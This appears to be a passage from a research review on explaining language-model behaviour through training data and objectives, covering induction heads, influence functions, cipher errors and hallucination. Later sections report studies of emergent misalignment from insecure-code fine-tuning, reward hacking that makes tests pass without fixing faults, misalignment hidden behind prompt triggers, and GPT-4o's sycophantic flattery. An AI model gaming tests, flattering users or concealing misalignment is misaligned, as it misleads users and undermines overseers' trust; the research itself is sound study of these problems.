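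Later theory predicts the timing more exactly. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) analyses a minimal task and a simplified transformer, and finds that the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context should make the head take about four times as long to emerge. Three of the directions in which the weights could move accounted for the head's emergence.

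### Removing a rare construction from the training text

English speakers can say "a beautiful five days", although "a" normally goes with a singular noun. The construction is rare. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, found 2,448 examples among the 11.5 million utterances of BabyLM, a collection of about 100 million words meant to match the amount of language a person might hear. A model that accepts the construction may have memorised such examples, or it may have learned the pattern from more common constructions.

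They trained small language models from scratch on different versions of the text and averaged the results over three seeds. To pass a test item, a model had to prefer the correct phrase to all four of its corrupted versions, such as "a five beautiful days" and "beautiful five days". Guessing would pass 6.25% of the items. Models trained on the full text passed 70%, and those trained without any of the 2,448 examples still passed 47%.

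Misra and Mahowald checked several other explanations. Their search might have missed some examples, so they simulated an imperfect search by leaving a few hundred altered phrases in the text, and the results hardly changed. They also tested whether models will learn any word order by replacing every example with an ungrammatical version, such as "five beautiful a days". Models trained on that text passed 37% of the tests for that order and about 43% of the tests for the real construction, which they had not seen.

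Something else in the text must therefore have taught the models the construction. The researchers removed one candidate at a time, along with the construction itself, and topped up the text with other sentences so that its length stayed the same:

- Phrases such as "the usual forty dollars fine", which have the same order after a different word, made almost no difference.
- Phrases such as "a few days", and sentences that treat an amount as singular, such as "six months is a long time", mattered a lot. Without relatives of this kind, the models found the unseen construction 36.5% less likely on average.
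- Adjectives follow "a" about 15 times as often as numbers do. Removing sentences until the two were equally common also had a large effect.

The last of these changes removed more than 570,000 utterances, so the researchers also removed the same number at random. That did much less damage, which means the harm came mainly from which sentences were missing, not how many.

### Dependence, mechanism and scale

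Each of these experiments shows that a property depends on some part of the training setup when the rest is held fixed. Misra and Mahowald's models relied on phrases such as "a few days" to learn a construction they had never seen, but the experiment doesn't show how. A model might have a single feature for "several things treated as one amount", or it might store many overlapping patterns about particular words. Removing the phrases from the training data would impair learning in either case, so telling the two apart requires examining the network.

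An intervention can also change more than the researcher intended. A word's grammatical neighbours are often close by and related in meaning, so the penalty on BERT's attention to them also penalises attention to words that are useful for other reasons. Misra and Mahowald's random deletions are a good precaution against this problem, but it is harder to think of an equivalent when the intervention changes the training objective.

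A part of training can matter even if changing it has no effect. When Misra and Mahowald left the 2,448 examples in, removing the related phrases did much less harm, because the models could learn from the examples directly. Either source can partly replace the other, so an experimenter who removed only one might underestimate both. Karkada and colleagues had the same difficulty with the circle of months, which remained after a similar deletion.

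This makes it risky to extend the results to larger models. Trillions of words of training data contain far more examples of "a beautiful five days" and related phrases, so removing one source might matter less. Results for the same model can also depend on when it is tested, as the fading advantage of early suppression in BERT shows. Few researchers can afford to retrain a frontier model even once to check whether the results hold.

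### Differences between runs

The 50 small models in *PolyPythias* give a better idea of how many runs an experiment like this needs. They began to answer better than chance after about 1,000 steps, or 2 billion tokens, close to when Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form. The timing hardly varied with the seed, so the training recipe they share can explain it.

Individual answers varied much more. On multiple-choice questions, two models that differed only in seed had similar overall accuracy, but their answers had an agreement of about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. With four options and 25% chance agreement, they would give the same answer to about 62% of the questions.

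Two of the ten runs of the largest model, which has 410 million weights, went wrong. Their loss suddenly spiked and their performance dropped. A random choice of three of those ten runs would have a 53% chance of including at least one of the two. Chen and colleagues and Misra and Mahowald each used three runs per condition. Their models may have been more stable, and a fall from 70% to 47% is hard to attribute to chance, but a single bad run could easily produce a difference of one or two points. Statistics of the weights showed that the two runs were unusual long before their scores fell, but the researchers needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict the final scores reliably, which is too late to save much computation.

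Some abilities appear in only a fraction of runs, even when nothing has gone wrong. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) describe small transformers that learn to judge whether brackets match, as in "(())". The training text leaves out every sequence with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in an impossible order, such as "))((", so a model can get every training example right either by checking the nesting or just by counting. Of the 100 models they trained, from ten seeds and ten orderings of the data, most counted and accepted "))((", but some checked the nesting and rejected it. As in the clustered runs of Zhao and colleagues, the recipe determines only how likely each outcome is.

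### Estimating the effect of data without retraining

Misra and Mahowald knew roughly which sentences to remove. A researcher who didn't might want to remove each of the 11.5 million utterances in turn, which would take 11.5 million training runs per seed. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) calls this kind of retraining typically infeasible. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) nevertheless treats retraining as the gold standard, which methods that need less compute try to approximate.

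The classical approximation is the influence function. Suppose training on N examples has reached the weights with the lowest average loss. Removing one example should then change the weights by approximately

change in weights = (1/N) × H⁻¹ × gradient of that example's loss

where H, the Hessian, describes how steeply the average loss curves in each direction. Multiplying the result by the gradient of some measurement, such as the loss on a test question, gives the change in that measurement.

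The formula is easy to check on a model with one weight that predicts the average of some numbers. If the loss on each number is half the squared error, H is 1. For the numbers 2, 4 and 9, the best weight is 5. The gradient for the 9 is 5 − 9 = −4, so the formula predicts that removing the 9 lowers the weight by 4/3, or about 1.33. The weight actually falls by 2, because the average of 2 and 4 is 3. With 100 numbers whose average is 5, the formula predicts that removing a 9 lowers the weight by 0.04, and the true change is about 0.0404. The formula is a linear approximation around the present data, so it works well only when the change is small.

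Neural networks don't meet the assumptions behind influence functions, because their loss has many minima and training may stop before it reaches any of them. Researchers also have to approximate the Hessian H, which would have 10¹⁸ entries for a billion weights. Unrolled differentiation is an alternative that follows an example's effect through every training step. Mlodozeniec and colleagues say it tends to predict better but takes more computation. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, influence functions approximate unrolled differentiation when training is long enough, which may be why influence functions work for networks at all.

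Datamodels take a more direct route. In the original version, from 2022, researchers train many networks on random subsets of the data and fit a simple formula that predicts a network's output from which examples were in its training set:

predicted output = constant + sum of the scores of the included examples

This learns from real retraining, but it needs a great many runs before it can predict anything, so it suits small networks.

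In *MAGIC*, Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom calculate the influence of every training example exactly by differentiating through an entire training run. They also fix the seed, which removes random variation between runs that no method could predict from the data. To test the method, they removed a random 1% of the training examples, retrained, and compared the actual losses with the predicted ones. The correlation was 0.96 for a small image classifier, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. The correlation was 0.97 when they fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion weights, while existing methods did no better than guessing.

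These results are impressive, but the comparison puts older methods at a disadvantage because most of them aim to predict the average over many runs. The method also requires training to respond smoothly to small changes in the data, and many standard training procedures have to be adjusted to meet that requirement. Removing a random 1% of the data is also an easy test. Someone who wants to explain a structure would remove a whole category of examples, and a linear prediction should be less reliable in that case because the examples' effects may all be in the same direction. The tests also cover only *MAGIC*'s predictions of losses, so they don't show whether it can predict if a circuit forms.

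Mlodozeniec and colleagues keep the randomness in training and try to predict the whole spread of outcomes. They train several networks, estimate how each would change without certain examples, and treat the results as a sample of what retraining would produce. On a small task with data about concrete, the predicted spread was closer to that of retrained networks than the spread of the original networks was. On handwritten digits, retraining confirmed their predictions about which examples change the spread but barely change the average. Nobody has shown that this works for the bracket task, where a useful prediction would be of the share of models that check the nesting.

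### Choosing data to produce a structure

Wang and Murfet turn the question round. Instead of asking which structure some data will produce, they ask which data will produce a structure they want, and they call this patterning. They start from measurements of how much each part of a network's structure responds to a small change in the data. If the table χ holds these responses, then

change in structure = χ × change in data

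change in data = χ⁺ × wanted change in structure

where χ⁺ reverses χ as nearly as possible, using the smallest change in the data that will do.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one extra unit of repeated phrases strengthens induction heads by 2 and does nothing else, while one extra unit of unusual word endings strengthens induction heads and a spelling circuit by 1 each. Adding one unit of word endings and removing half a unit of repeated phrases would then strengthen only the spelling circuit by 1, because the two effects on the induction heads cancel.

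Wang and Murfet tried this on a two-layer language model with 3 million weights. They identified the words in the training text that most affected the induction heads. These were mostly words in repeated phrases. They then changed how much these words counted towards the loss, training four models for each setting. When the words didn't count towards the loss, induction heads hardly formed. When they counted four times as much as usual, the heads formed earlier, and models often had three of them instead of one or two. Olsson and colleagues had already shown that induction heads depend on the architecture, and this experiment shows that they also depend on repetition in the data.

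The bracket task was a harder test because the aim was to change which rule a model learns. In the theory behind patterning, a solution's complexity is roughly how precisely the weights must be set for it to work. Among solutions with the same loss, an ideal Bayesian learner favors the less complex one. Wang and Murfet assume that gradient descent behaves similarly, a hypothesis they say has some support. They therefore looked for training examples that would make one of the two solutions more complex.

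They found two kinds of sequences. Some are correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end, such as "(())))". Others have nearly equal numbers of each bracket. Both rules reject all of these sequences, so the correct answers don't favor either rule. The researchers added each kind to the training data in turn and trained another 100 models. They measured the models' average accuracy on sequences like "))((", which is near zero for a model that counts brackets and near 100% for one that checks the nesting.

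| Training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 31% |
| With nearly nested sequences added | 0.4% |
| With nearly equal sequences added | 50% |

The nearly nested sequences made the nesting solution more complex and left counting about the same, as planned, and all 100 models learned to count. The nearly equal sequences also moved the results in the intended direction. Wang and Murfet had chosen them to make counting more complex, but when they measured the models, both solutions had become simpler, nesting more so than counting. They suspect that the change in the data was too large for a method that assumes small changes. The retraining results alone would have seemed to support their explanation, and they learned that it was partly wrong only because they also measured the trained networks.

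## Tracing a language model's errors and unwanted traits to its training

People who use commercial language models usually notice a behaviour they don't want, such as a false date or a flattering answer, and then ask what in the training caused it. Researchers have predicted some of these behaviours from the objective before testing any model, and have traced others by retraining models. For the rest, the only explanation is the one the developer gave afterwards.

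### Errors predicted from next-word prediction

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) derived several predictions from the models' training objective, including the prediction that GPT-4 would count less accurately when the right answer was an uncommon number. They reasoned as biologists do about birds. Clark's nutcrackers store thousands of seeds each year and have to find them months later, so biologists would expect them to have better spatial memory than scrub jays, which rely much less on stored seeds. Experiments confirm this. The equivalent task for a language model is predicting the next word of Internet text.

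McCoy and colleagues used Bayes' rule to argue that this should make it favour common text. The most probable output for a given input is the one with the highest value of

P(input | output) × P(output)

In a cipher, only one output fits the input, so P(output) shouldn't affect the answer. But networks rarely rule out any output completely. If the model gives several outputs some chance of fitting, the more common text has an advantage.

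One of their test sentences was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", written in rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. It turns "owl" into "bjy" and "own" into "bja". With invented numbers, the choice looks like this:

| | "owl" | "own" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the word in this sentence | 0.0001 | 0.3 |
| Fit to "bjy", for a weak decoder | 0.9 | 0.1 |
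| Product | 0.00009 | 0.03 |
| Fit to "bjy", for a strong decoder | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |
| Product | 0.0001 | 0.00003 |

The weak decoder reads the letters correctly nine times out of ten but still chooses "own", as GPT-4 did. The strong decoder chooses "owl" by only about three to one.

GPT-4 decoded 51% of rot-13 messages correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence from a news site, and 13% when it was a jumble of words. It also reversed the order of a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was an ordinary sentence, and 53% when the result was improbable.

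How common a task was also affected accuracy. In C4, a large collection of web text, the most common shifts are 1, 3 and 13. GPT-4 scored 82% with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2, which can't be harder than both. Sorting provided a control. Alphabetical order appears in C4 about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4 scored 80% on alphabetical sorting and 32% on reverse alphabetical sorting. Ascending and descending order appear about equally often, and GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well both ways (82% and 80%).

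The mistakes also mostly fit the theory. When the cipher used a rare shift, GPT-4 could hardly decode the input and often produced famous quotations instead, including the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be". Other mistakes need a further explanation. GPT-4 once decoded "decision" as "decryption", a rarer word, presumably because the instructions were about ciphers.

Nobody retrained GPT-4 to test these predictions, and C4 is only a stand-in for OpenAI's data. Rot-13 is by far the most common cipher in C4, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues can only suggest that GPT-4's training text had a different mix of documents. A direct test would be to add more rot-2 text to the training data and see whether the gap closed. In the journal version, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) extend the evidence to five models, including Claude 3 and Llama 3.

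### Models trained to reason

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results) to write out a chain of thought before it answers. By the same kind of reasoning, this new objective should change the model's behaviour. Rewards for correct answers should make it better at ciphers, but it was probably also trained heavily on next-word prediction, which should leave some preference for common text.

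*When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found that o1's accuracy on shift ciphers was 92% for the most probable answers and 47% for the least probable. o1 did about as well on rare versions of tasks as on common ones until the researchers made the tasks harder. For example, when every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order.

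Predictions about which tasks are harder are difficult to test by accuracy alone when a model gets nearly everything right, so McCoy and colleagues also counted the tokens in o1's hidden chain of thought. The model formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%, but used far more tokens for the second letters. GPT-4 had scored 76% with first letters and 3% with second letters.

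More tokens may not mean the model needed more steps, though. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a study of open reasoning models in which 30% to 60% of the steps had minimal effect on the answers to maths questions. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, thinks that such models mostly do "approximate retrieval" from their training data, and that the written steps help retrieve the right material. When his lab replaced a model's correct reasoning steps with wrong or irrelevant ones, the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task.

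In a later paper, *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025), OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini did much better on ciphers than GPT-4o, particularly on Atbash, which reverses the alphabet and is rarer in training text than shift ciphers. This suggests that training for reasoning makes a model depend less on how common a task is in its training text. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no comparable reasoning mode, did better still, so something else in a model's training can have a similar effect.

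The o1 results are two years old and models have improved a great deal since, so we can't infer from them how large the effect is today. Predictions about rare tasks are also hard to test because outsiders can't see the training data of most leading models. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) addresses this by using five obscure programming languages that developers have little commercial reason to train models on. These languages have 340 to more than 60,000 times fewer public code repositories than Python.

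### Why models invent birthdays

Favouring common text doesn't explain why a model makes up an answer when it could say "I don't know". When DeepSeek-V3 was asked for the researcher Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training on text alone would produce errors like this even if every sentence in the training data were true.

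They compare writing true statements with the apparently easier job of recognising them. Suppose we mix equal numbers of true statements from the training distribution and random false ones, and use the model to sort them. If there are E possible false statements, we accept a statement when the model gives it a probability above 1/E and reject it otherwise. The main inequality, in its simplest form, is

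error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

The error rate is how often the model generates a false statement, V is the number of possible true statements, and δ measures poor calibration. δ is the difference between the accepted statements' share of the model's probability and their share of real text. If they get 80% of the model's probability but make up 70% of real text, δ is 0.1.

The proof is short:

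1. Because the mixture is half true and half false, twice the misclassification rate is the share of true text that we reject plus the share of false statements that we accept.
2. The model gives each accepted false statement a probability above 1/E. It therefore generates accepted false statements at least as often as their share of all false statements.
3. If we reject a certain share of the true text, the model gives the rejected statements about that much probability in total, to within δ. Each rejected true statement gets at most 1/E, so all of them together get at most V/E. The rest must go to false statements.
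4. Adding these two amounts of false text gives the inequality.

Suppose the model has never seen a person's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. One date is true and 364 are false. Since 1/365 is below 1/364, we reject every date. This misclassifies only the true half of the mixture, so the misclassification rate is ½. With δ equal to 0, the model's error rate must be at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. Its actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

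A model that always says "I don't know" avoids these errors, but its δ is 1 if the training text always gives a date. The training objective discourages a large δ. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is the slope of the loss when the probabilities of all accepted statements are scaled up or down together. If δ isn't zero, some rescaling lowers the loss, and gradient descent should find it. Published measurements of GPT-4 fit this, since the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

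For facts that follow no pattern, they also predict how often a model will be wrong. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model trained only on that text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The number of facts seen once is used to estimate how many the model has never seen, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. But the theorem subtracts a margin of (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples. With perfect calibration, it guarantees an error rate of only about 8% for a million examples and about 18% for 100 million.

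The architecture can cause errors too. A model whose input is only the previous two words can't determine whether "She lost it and was completely out of" should end in "her mind" or "his mind". If half of such sentences start with "She" and half with "He", it must be wrong at least half the time. Kalai and colleagues put letter-counting errors in the same category. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, reliably counts one.

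The argument depends on how one defines a false statement. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier framework, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, did not define truth in terms of meaning. A statement was a fact if it could appear in the source documents, so a model trained on Wikipedia counted as hallucinating whenever it produced a statement that wasn't there, even a true one. The 2025 paper instead starts from a set of valid statements and assumes that the training text contains only those. Real text contains mistakes, which Kalai and colleagues expect to raise the error rate further.

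### Tests that reward guessing

The inequality covers models trained only to match the distribution of text. Developers then train them further, partly to reduce false answers. Kalai and colleagues largely blame the remaining errors on how people grade models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know".

Suppose two models have each learned the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One responds "I don't know" to the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, gets 10 of the 40 right and scores 70, with 30 false answers. If the test deducted a point for each wrong answer, the second model's score would drop to 40.

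Kalai and colleagues propose telling models the penalty in advance. A test might instruct them to answer only if they are more than t confident, and take off t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. With a confidence of c, the expected score from answering is

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when c is greater than t. At t = 0.9 a mistake costs 9 points, so a model that is 80% sure expects to lose a point by answering.

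This part of the explanation is plausible but less well established than the inequality. A benchmark usually measures a finished model and doesn't change its weights. It affects training indirectly, when developers choose the recipe that scores best, much as evolution selects among learning machines in Poggio's scheme. Kalai and colleagues argue for this link but don't test it by retraining models. One could test it by training two copies of a model on the same data, one rewarded under right-or-wrong grading and the other under grading with penalties for wrong answers, and comparing how often they invent birthdays.

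### Insecure code and its two controls

In 2025 Betley and colleagues used retraining to explain an unwanted trait. They fine-tuned (further trained) well-behaved language models on examples in which the assistant writes code with security holes. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on their work, the models then began to give toxic and other harmful answers to general questions unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues named this effect emergent misalignment. It was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

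They also trained models on two other datasets:

| The user asks for | The assistant writes | Broad misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Help with code | Insecure code | Yes |
| Help with code | Secure code | Largely absent |
| Insecure code, for teaching | Insecure code | Largely absent |

It seems to matter that the assistant in the training examples gives insecure code to someone who hasn't asked for it. The cause can't simply be that any fine-tuning on code wears away a model's earlier safety training, because the models trained on secure code had much the same kind of extra training. The insecure code alone can't be the cause either, because the models trained on code for teaching learned to write the same code.

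A Bayesian sketch shows why it might matter whether the user asked for insecure code. Suppose training could produce either a malicious assistant, with an initial probability of 1%, or a helpful one. The malicious assistant would slip insecure code into half its answers, and the helpful one into 1%. Training on one such answer raises the probability of a malicious assistant to 34%, and a second to 96%. If the user asks for insecure code for a class, both assistants would write it, so the probability stays at 1%.

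Gradient descent doesn't literally update probabilities like this, and the sketch leaves out other possibilities. For example, an assistant that is careless about security but otherwise harmless would fit the training data just as well. The controls don't explain why training favours the broad solution over this narrow one. *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026) attributes this preference to an inductive bias.

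The effect doesn't depend on code. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) fine-tuned several models on misaligned answers in several domains, after which 16.67% to 35% of the models' answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning on aligned answers in the same domains rarely had this effect.

### Permission to cheat

In November 2025, Anthropic reported a related result in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task, for example by making a program pass its tests without fixing the fault. In the study, a model that learned to do this during reinforcement learning also began to misbehave in other ways. This other misbehaviour was less common when the instructions during training described the hacking as permitted.

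This resembles the control in which insecure code was requested for teaching, because the rewarded behaviour stays the same and only its description changes. Cheating against the user's wishes suggests a dishonest assistant, but an obedient assistant might also cheat if given permission. Researchers call this method inoculation prompting. It is a possible remedy and also a good test of the explanation, which predicts that a few words in the instructions will change how the model behaves elsewhere.

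However, the remedy may hide some of the problem. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can leave the misalignment in place, behind triggers in the context. A model trained with permission to cheat might behave well on ordinary questions and badly whenever a prompt resembles its training. In a February 2026 post, Riché and a co-author raise a similar concern that inoculation prompting may teach the model to tie what it learns to the wording of the training prompt. To rule this out, researchers have to test the model with both ordinary prompts and prompts like those it saw in training. The same concern applies to the models trained on insecure code requested for teaching.

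### Persona features

Retraining showed that the user's apparent wishes matter, but it did not show what changes inside the model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by OpenAI researchers, investigates that change. A persona here is a character that the model can write as, such as a helpful assistant or a villain. According to the summary of this line of work in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), researchers can use single persona-like features to make a model more or less misaligned.

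*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* gives a more detailed list. Most of the features that stood out had nothing obvious to do with misalignment, and responded to things like the structure of the prompt. But the same meaningful groups changed in every model:

- Fine-tuning on misaligned answers strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation, roleplay and requests to bypass a model's restrictions.
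- It weakened features for refusing requests, responding to a crisis, empathetic language and the model's identity as an assistant.

The pattern was clearest in the middle layers. Nobody would have predicted this list from a dataset of insecure code. The list also makes the careless assistant a less likely explanation, because carelessness about security wouldn't obviously require more sarcasm or less empathy.

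A feature that stands out after fine-tuning could be a by-product of the misalignment rather than its cause. To address this, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies a small set of persona directions before any misaligned model exists. It then intervenes on these directions, partly to test whether they are enough to produce the behaviour, and compares each intervention with a matched random one. If the directions were there beforehand, fine-tuning only has to strengthen them. This would help explain why the broad solution is easy to reach and why, as other researchers have found, independently fine-tuned models end up with nearly the same direction for misalignment.

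The explanation therefore has to go back to the original training on text, where the model presumably learned to write in the voices of many kinds of character. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* emphasizes the later safety training more, and argues that narrow fine-tuning erodes it. The two accounts are compatible, since fine-tuning could strengthen one persona and weaken the assistant persona at the same time, as the list of features suggests.

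*BLOCK-EM* (2026) combines the study of features with retraining. It tries to prevent emergent misalignment by blocking some of a sparse autoencoder's features during fine-tuning. The autoencoder is trained beforehand and kept fixed, so the features stay the same throughout. Blocking features during training is a stricter test than adjusting them in a finished model. If a model learns the narrow task with the features blocked and doesn't become misaligned, training normally relies on those features to produce the misalignment. As with other interventions on an autoencoder's features, though, success wouldn't show that the model has exactly those features.

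### Explanations from developers

Developers often have to explain a trait after it has reached the public. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

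OpenAI initially explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", according to a statement reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). The company uses signals such as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down people give answers. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought this explanation lacked substance. He much preferred the longer one published on 2 May, which describes how OpenAI trains and tests its updates, and compared it to a good report on a system outage.

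The explanation makes sense. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so a model trained to earn their approval should learn to agree. But if the update had made GPT-4o curt, OpenAI could have explained that too, by saying that people reward short answers.

Withdrawing the update showed that something in it was responsible, but not which part. If an update makes three changes to training, they can be combined in eight ways, and a rollback compares only the version with all three and the version with none. Two changes might each be harmless alone but cause sycophancy together. To test its explanation, OpenAI could have trained the update again without the extra weight on short-term feedback, ideally with several seeds, and measured the sycophancy of each version. It didn't report such an experiment. The remedies OpenAI planned in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* wouldn't have isolated the cause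 either, because they included changes to both training and the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with each conversation.

A more recent explanation has the same weakness. In 2025 researchers at Apple reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed under surprisingly simple conditions. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine in July 2026 that this was due to a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete, that models since GPT-5.5 don't have the problem, and that it would be interesting to revisit the results. Even if newer models pass Apple's tests, that wouldn't confirm his explanation, because they differ from the old ones in many ways besides the quirk. To confirm it, someone would have to retrain an old model with only the quirk removed.
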